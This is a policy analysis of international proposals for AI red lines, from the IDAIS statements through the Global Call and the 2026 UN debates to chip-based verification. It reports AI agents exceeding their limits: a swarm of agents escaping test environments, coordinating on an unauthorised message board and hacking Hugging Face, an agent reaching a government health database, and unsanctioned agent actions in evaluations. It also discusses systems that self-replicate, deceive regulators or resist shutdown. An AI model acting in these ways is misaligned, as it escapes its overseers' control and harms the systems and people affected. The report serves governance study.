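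Around the time of the launch, OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, published *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. The post, which represents its authors' views and not the OECD's, mentions the IDAIS scientists' earlier call for red lines and adds that the Singapore Consensus "likewise emphasises the importance" of technical red lines or risk thresholds.

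The post says the Singapore Consensus "emphasises" red lines and thresholds. That is fair for thresholds, which the Singapore Consensus discusses at more length, but too strong for red lines, which it mentions only once, as something researchers have yet to develop. The post cites that single mention as evidence of a growing consensus on prohibitions, but the mention does not support that conclusion.

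### Ten examples and no official list

The campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", according to its website, and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them in talks. Those who signed in Beijing endorsed five particular limits, while signatories of the Call endorsed the idea that governments should agree on some. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular limit. The organisers also note that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views.

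They do offer ten examples, six on how people may use AI and four on how systems may behave.

| Subject | IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, website, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and self-improvement | No ability to do either "without explicit human approval and assistance" | No systems able to replicate or "significantly" improve themselves "without explicit human authorization" |
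| Weapons of mass destruction | No substantial increase in anyone's ability to design them; no breach of the biological or chemical weapons conventions | No deployment of systems that "facilitate" their development or breach those conventions |
| Cyberattacks | No ability to carry out seriously harmful attacks autonomously | No "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
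| Power-seeking | No actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | None |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | No ability to mislead them consistently about the other four lines | None |
| Shutdown | None | No systems that people cannot terminate at once if they lose control |
| Nuclear command | None | No delegation of launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
| Autonomous weapons | None | No killing without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
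| Mass surveillance | None | No use of AI for mass surveillance or social scoring |
| Impersonation | None | No systems that pass themselves off to users as human |
| Children | None | No child sexual abuse material; no hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
| Mass persuasion | None | No use of systems that out-persuade human experts to manipulate large populations |

The right-hand column may differ from what readers saw in September 2025, because the organisers have since edited the website. Their additions include references to a March 2026 report from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and Anthropic's refusal early that year to drop its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons from a Pentagon contract. The examples themselves are undated, but the OECD.AI post shows that at least surveillance,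 impersonation, child abuse material, autonomous weapons, biological weapons and self-replication were already under discussion around the launch.

### Three lines that changed

The Global Call's line on self-replication omits the words "and assistance" from the Beijing wording, so it requires only human authorisation. The systems in the Fudan University experiments most clearly failed to meet the assistance condition, but the new wording probably still covers them, since a system that can copy itself when told to can also do so without authorisation unless something blocks it. However, the change weakens the line for automated AI research, because a developer could authorise a long run of self-improvement once and then leave the system to continue without human assistance.

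On weapons, "facilitate" replaces "substantially increase". This avoids the question of how much help is substantial, but the new wording could cover almost any competent AI chemistry tutor. The line is narrower in one respect, because it prohibits only deployment, so a company could train such a system and keep it in the laboratory.

The cyberattack line changes most. A system crosses the Beijing line if it is able to mount a serious attack alone. The version on the website covers only uncontrolled release, so a developer could build the same system and offer it to vetted customers. The organisers say the line should cover at least three cases: mass social engineering by novices using AI (tricking people into giving up their passwords, for instance); attacks on well-defended infrastructure that a system conducts from start to finish; and finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster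 than defenders can repair them. The third case also depends on the defenders, so a model could cross the line because software companies had become slower at issuing patches.

The first of those cases extends the red line to people who use AI as a tool, whom the Beijing statement's line on cyberattacks does not cover. IDAIS's 2026 London Declaration also warned about human attackers, saying that non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level attack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University.

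The shutdown example resembles the Ditchley demand to terminate any system that crosses a red line, though the organisers credit the Universal Guidelines for the example. Under the Global Call's version, building a system that nobody can terminate would itself cross a red line.

### What happened to power-seeking and deception

The OECD.AI post suggests why power-seeking is missing. It quotes the Beijing statement's wording of that red line as its example of a prohibition that is hard to define. It is unclear, for instance, whether a persuasive answer counts, or whether a system crosses the line by acquiring more computing power for a harmless task that a user gave it. As a possible replacement, the post suggests prohibiting any action that leaves a system with "a substantially greater capability" to reach its future goals. This would be easier to test than "unduly" because testers would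 not have to judge whether the increase was proper. But it would also prohibit an agent from installing useful software at its owner's request, so regulators would need a list of exceptions.

More generally, the post recommends drawing two boundaries for each red line, one around clearly acceptable conduct and one around clearly unacceptable conduct, and then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This is a sensible way to define terms, and applying it to the Beijing line on power-seeking would have been better than dropping that line. According to the post, self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions.

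The line on impersonation does not replace the missing line on deception, because it protects users from mistaking a machine for a person, while the Beijing line on deception protects the tests on which all the other lines depend. The omission is odd, because the signatories mention systems that have "already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior" and the Shanghai statement was largely about such systems. The organisers might place deception under loss of control, one of six areas that they say came up in every workshop they held, but none of the ten examples mentions it explicitly.

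Even with a well-defined line, developers would have to show that their systems do not cross it. The OECD.AI post says "probably they cannot" do this for today's large language models, because the models' inner workings are too opaque for a confident prediction. A successful analysis would probably show that the system does cross the line, since models trained to imitate people also pick up unsafe behaviour. The post proposes imposing the requirement anyway, just as nuclear operators must prove an extremely low probability of failure before switching a plant on, whether or not they yet know how to design one that safe.

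This is consistent with the burden of proof in the Beijing and Venice statements. If no developer of language models can make the case, a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to keep existing systems off the market. The post accepts that developers might have to go "back to the drawing board". Few governments are likely to agree to that for products already in wide use, so they would probably weaken either the red lines or the standard of proof.

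### Enforcement: inspectors instead of market access

The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes three levels of enforcement. A treaty would align rules across countries so that companies could not escape them by moving. National regulators would license advanced systems, carry out compulsory safety audits and impose severe penalties. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, could write standard audit procedures and check that systems from any company or country comply.

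The IDAIS-Venice statement also combines national authorities, audits and an international body. That body would start by coordinating the authorities and ensuring that states adopt basic precautions, with a regime to prevent the development of dangerous models following in the longer term. The Global Call puts the treaty first, and its inspectors would examine the AI systems themselves. This is a bigger concession for a state with leading AI companies, because the inspectors would need some access to those companies' most valuable property. The Call's plan therefore needs ways to check claims without exposing secrets, but it does not include the research that the Venice statement proposes to fund.

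The penalties also fall on different parties. Both IDAIS statements of 2024 would deny market access to countries that fall short of the common standard. Under the Call's plan, national regulators would punish companies, and a state that stayed out would face no penalty. The organisers cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons as evidence that middle powers can produce binding rules when the largest military powers refuse to join. The nuclear weapons treaty is a discouraging precedent, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would similarly leave out the home countries of most leading developers.

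The Call omits some of the Venice statement's proposals, including contingency plans for emergencies and early-warning thresholds. A regulator following the Call's plan would therefore have less guidance when a model is close to a red line but has not crossed it.

### Who signed both

Eleven of the people named prominently on the home page of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had signed in Beijing or Venice: Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Song, Hadfield, Yi Zeng, Trager and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The Call's longer list of signatories includes five more: Adam Gleave, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum. In total, 16 of the 40 people who signed at least one of the two statements also signed the Call, including 13 of the 24 who signed in Beijing.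 Fu Ying and the Safe AI Forum's founders, Heide and McGurk, are not on the list.

Eight of the 16 also contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2025: Bengio, Russell, Song, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng, Trager and Gleave. In total, at least 21 of the roughly 110 Singapore contributors signed the Call, including six of the eight planners. Three of these signatories come from the Call's organising bodies. Russell founded CHAI, Mark Nitzberg is its executive director, and Nicolas Moës is the executive director of The Future Society. The campaign's organisers therefore had first-hand knowledge of the Singapore text, although the overlap in names doesn't show who influenced whom.

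Three organisations connect the Call to IDAIS. FAR.AI housed the Safe AI Forum at the time of the Beijing and Venice meetings, the Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the Beijing meeting, and the chief executive of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing. The signatory listed as "SAIF" is the Safe AI Fund, not the Safe AI Forum, which uses the same initials. Z.ai is the most interesting of the three because it signed as a company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, though some of their senior staff signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai endorsed only the principle that governments should agree on limits.

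### Where the new examples may have come from

The IDAIS signatories were mostly computer scientists and specialists in AI governance. The Call adds former presidents and ministers, economists, human rights advocates and disarmament officials, among them Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the OPCW. The organisers do not say who proposed which example, but the new examples may reflect the new signatories. Child safety is on the list, and the signatories include Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's rights group 5Rights, and the organisations ChildSafeNet and the Safe AI for Children Alliance. The surveillance example would fit the inclusion of Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and the director general of Reporters Without Borders.

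The Global Call justifies some of its ten examples on the grounds that states have already accepted the principle. It describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which governments can agree. For the nuclear example, it cites the 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep such decisions in human hands. For the surveillance example, it cites a non-binding recommendation adopted by all 193 UNESCO members. Existing agreement explains these two examples better than the make-up of the coalition does. The Global Call cites no such precedent for the examples on children and autonomous weapons, so the coalition's make-up may explain more there. It cannot explain every choice, since none of the ten examples concerns jobs, even though the text warns of mass unemployment and three Nobel laureates in economics signed it.

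## What governments did before the end-of-2026 deadline

The organisers of the Global Call wanted states to endorse some initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. They suggested turning the pledges AI companies had made in Seoul into shared thresholds, which governments could write into regulation and procurement rules. The summit's declaration endorsed no red lines. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed it, that it contained no concrete commitments, and that it recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States and China both endorsed it. The United States had not signed the previous year's statement, and presumably found this one easier to join because it required nothing of its signatories. Dawn reports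 criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The organisers' next steps were a brief on red lines from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a consultation through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

In September 2026 the panel published on a related subject, the risks of misaligned AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident is useful evidence for anyone drafting a red line on loss of control, but diplomats would still have to write a rule based on it.

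Red lines were only one of many concerns at the UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the meeting's subjects as the safe development of AI, capacity gaps in developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, and social and economic effects. In a United Nations transcript, apparently from that meeting, one speaker complained that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The speaker also warned that "interoperability must not mean regulatory uniformity", which is in tension with the market-access clause in the IDAIS statements of 2024.

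### The General Assembly, September to December 2026

By September, AI had become a central topic in the General Assembly's debate. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) counts 128 of 194 delegations that raised it, compared with five four years earlier. On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation notes that Australia's prime minister disclosed on the same day that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

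The organisers wanted a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement by the end of 2026 to open treaty talks. The closest thing to such a statement came on 21 September, when leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) names Finland and Norway among the countries and lists the proposals as mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution. The leaders were now asking for much of what the scientists had asked for in Venice, although mandatory testing is not a prohibition and binding measures are harder to negotiate than to call for.

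Russia proposed the resolution that did advance, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. A committee of the General Assembly approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and adds that the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing AI for development, and RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes it as supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It excludes military uses, so it does not cover two of the campaign's ten examples, autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

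The vote is a poor guide to states' views on red lines. Norway voted against the draft two months after joining the call for binding measures. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun, and Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the second Global Dialogue. States agree far more readily on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a majority twice the size.

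### The United States and China

The American objection dates from the week of the Call's launch. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Axios (2025), which quotes the speech, adds that no American official spoke at a meeting on red lines alongside the Assembly that week. A year later, Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

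This objection is to UN authority over AI, not to every form of cooperation. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that in the same week of 2025 President Trump proposed an AI-enabled system to verify the ban on biological weapons, and that American diplomats favoured working with "like-minded nations". A coalition outside the UN might therefore be more acceptable to Washington than a General Assembly resolution, but a binding treaty with an international inspectorate probably would not be.

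China's stated position is close to the opposite. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, cites a 2026 keynote speech by Xi Jinping on building a "just and equitable system" for global AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's continuing work on a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. However, we can't infer from China's support for global governance which limits it would accept on its own developers.

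Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails on AI when they met in 2026, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which does not mention any agreed limit. The Center on International Cooperation also reports a "narrow" deal between the two countries on AI incidents. Such a deal is closer to the emergency planning proposed in Venice than to a red line, because it covers what happens after something goes wrong.

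The US government has made its own arrangement with the companies. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump had already promoted the term "Super Intelligence" at the UN. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

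The outside audits resemble part of the Venice framework, under which states would have made them compulsory. An international agreement would also oblige each government to impose the rules on every developer in its territory, and other governments would have grounds to complain if it didn't. A company can withdraw from the accord, and a later administration can lose interest in it. The accord also commits China to nothing in return, so it does little for an American company that fears a Chinese competitor will take the risks the American company has agreed to avoid.

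### The campaign after its launch

The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries in the six months after the launch, including one in Delhi during the summit and one at UNESCO in Paris. Participants included representatives of the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, along with researchers from AI companies. The organisers do not list the American or Chinese government among them.

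They report that six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the safety of children. That independence is doubtful, because the same campaign convened all six meetings and people who attend a workshop on red lines have usually read the existing proposals. The areas also don't specify limits, so two delegations can agree that cyberattacks matter and still disagree about whether to ban a capable model or just restrict who may use it. Surveillance is on the campaign's list of examples but is not among the six.

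The organisers' claims of political support need more care. Their website lists, among developments since the launch, support for binding international guardrails from China's premier, Li Qiang, the American vice president, JD Vance, and Pope Francis, but quotes none of them. Francis asked for "a binding international treaty" on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace of January 2024, but he died five months before the Call was launched. Li proposed the cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which shows that he supports international governance but not obviously binding limits. The claim about Vance is the hardest to accept, because he warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and Kratsios has since rejected global governance twice on behalf of the same administration. The campaign should not count Vance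 as a supporter unless he has changed his mind.

### Twenty countries without a frontier developer

If the United States stays out, the organisers' fallback is a treaty among middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* gives some idea of what those countries could contribute. Schwab and four co-authors define a middle power as a jurisdiction that matters as a market or a rule-maker but hosts no developer of frontier models. They read the primary legal texts of 19 countries and the EU as they stood on 30 July 2026, and coded each provision under one of four headings: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. If they confirmed that a country had no provision, they recorded that too.

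Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample have provisions under at least three headings, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". By contrast, a system can cross the Beijing red lines on replication and cyberattacks before anyone is hurt. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models has the power to act on the results.

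A treaty on capabilities would therefore require most of these countries to write a new kind of law and apply it to companies they can neither license nor tax. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the domestic gaps before anyone agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. This seems right, at least for incident reporting, which is useful whether or not a treaty follows. The study is a working paper with ties to the campaign, though its findings do not reflect well on the campaign's plan. One co-author works at The Future Society, and two of the Call's lead organisers appear in the acknowledgements.

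### London and Beijing

The scientists behind the original red lines had by then turned to more immediate dangers. The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had restricted public access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The London statement (full text in Tsinghua AIR, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*) concerns cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. It does not use the term "red lines", and it mentions loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months before, only as one of the risks ahead.

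On cyberattacks, the signatories write that "some damage is now likely" because preparation has lagged. They want governments and developers to set capability thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. During the delay, trusted defenders would use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. This remedy is milder than the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which would rule out such a model altogether, but the London signatories want it written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

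They expect the danger in biology to arrive somewhat later, and they propose tiered oversight for it, similar to the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The authorities would get early access to the riskiest models, and orders for synthetic DNA and RNA would have to be screened. Until defences improve, only vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, would have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and data.

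Governments with strong cyber agencies seem to share the sense of urgency. *Five Eyes warn AI cyber risks are rising within months* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in June the cyber security heads of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned company boards, rather than other states, that the shift in risk was happening within months.

A separate effort in Beijing is still comparing rules. On 23 January 2026, Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU) launched a research project with the investment firm Qiming Venture Partners on "Building Global Consensus on AI Guardrails". *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) lists its aims as mapping existing guardrails, finding where they agree and differ, and proposing ways to build consensus. Speakers at the launch disagreed about priorities. According to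 Peking University iGCU (2026), Wu Zhiqiang of the university's AI institute in Wuhan wanted to put resources into realistic "systemic risks" before hypothetical future threats, while Jason Zhou of Concordia AI called for specific risk assessments and model testing. *Building Artificial Intelligence Guardrails* (Peking University iGCU, 2026) describes a June review of the project's first report, a survey of AI governance around the world. The experts named in it all came from Chinese institutions, and the team was still revising the report.

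### Have the 2026 models crossed the Beijing lines?

The red line on cyberattacks has probably been crossed. It covers systems able to carry out seriously harmful attacks on their own, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face acted without authorisation. The British government's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. The remaining doubt is whether the harm would count as "serious". The line makes no exception for human approval or for restricted access, such as Anthropic imposed in April. The line on self-improvement does allow what people both approve and assist, so Anthropic's supervised use of Claude in its own research complies, but approval alone would not be enough.

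### Could anyone check?

A state that gives up a dangerous capability wants to know that its rivals have done the same. This is harder to verify for AI than for missiles, which inspectors can count, because anyone with access to a model file can copy it and a prohibited training run looks much like a permitted one from outside the building. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House analysis that is pessimistic for related reasons: private firms hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce them. On that view, meaningful coordination becomes feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

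Researchers on verification argue that inspectors should start with the hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider AI development and deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips, which are physical objects in large buildings. They identify six largely independent ways to check what those chips are doing. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. A state trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested, and that it would need safeguards against abuse.

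This answers the objection better for some rules than for others. Monitoring of this kind could eventually help show that a developer had declared a large training run, or had run the agreed tests on a model before deploying it widely. It could not settle whether an agent had "unduly" increased its influence. It would also be of little use once a developer had published a model's weights, because people can then run copies on far fewer chips than the inspectors would be watching. The London signatories call such releases irreversible, so they want models tested first.
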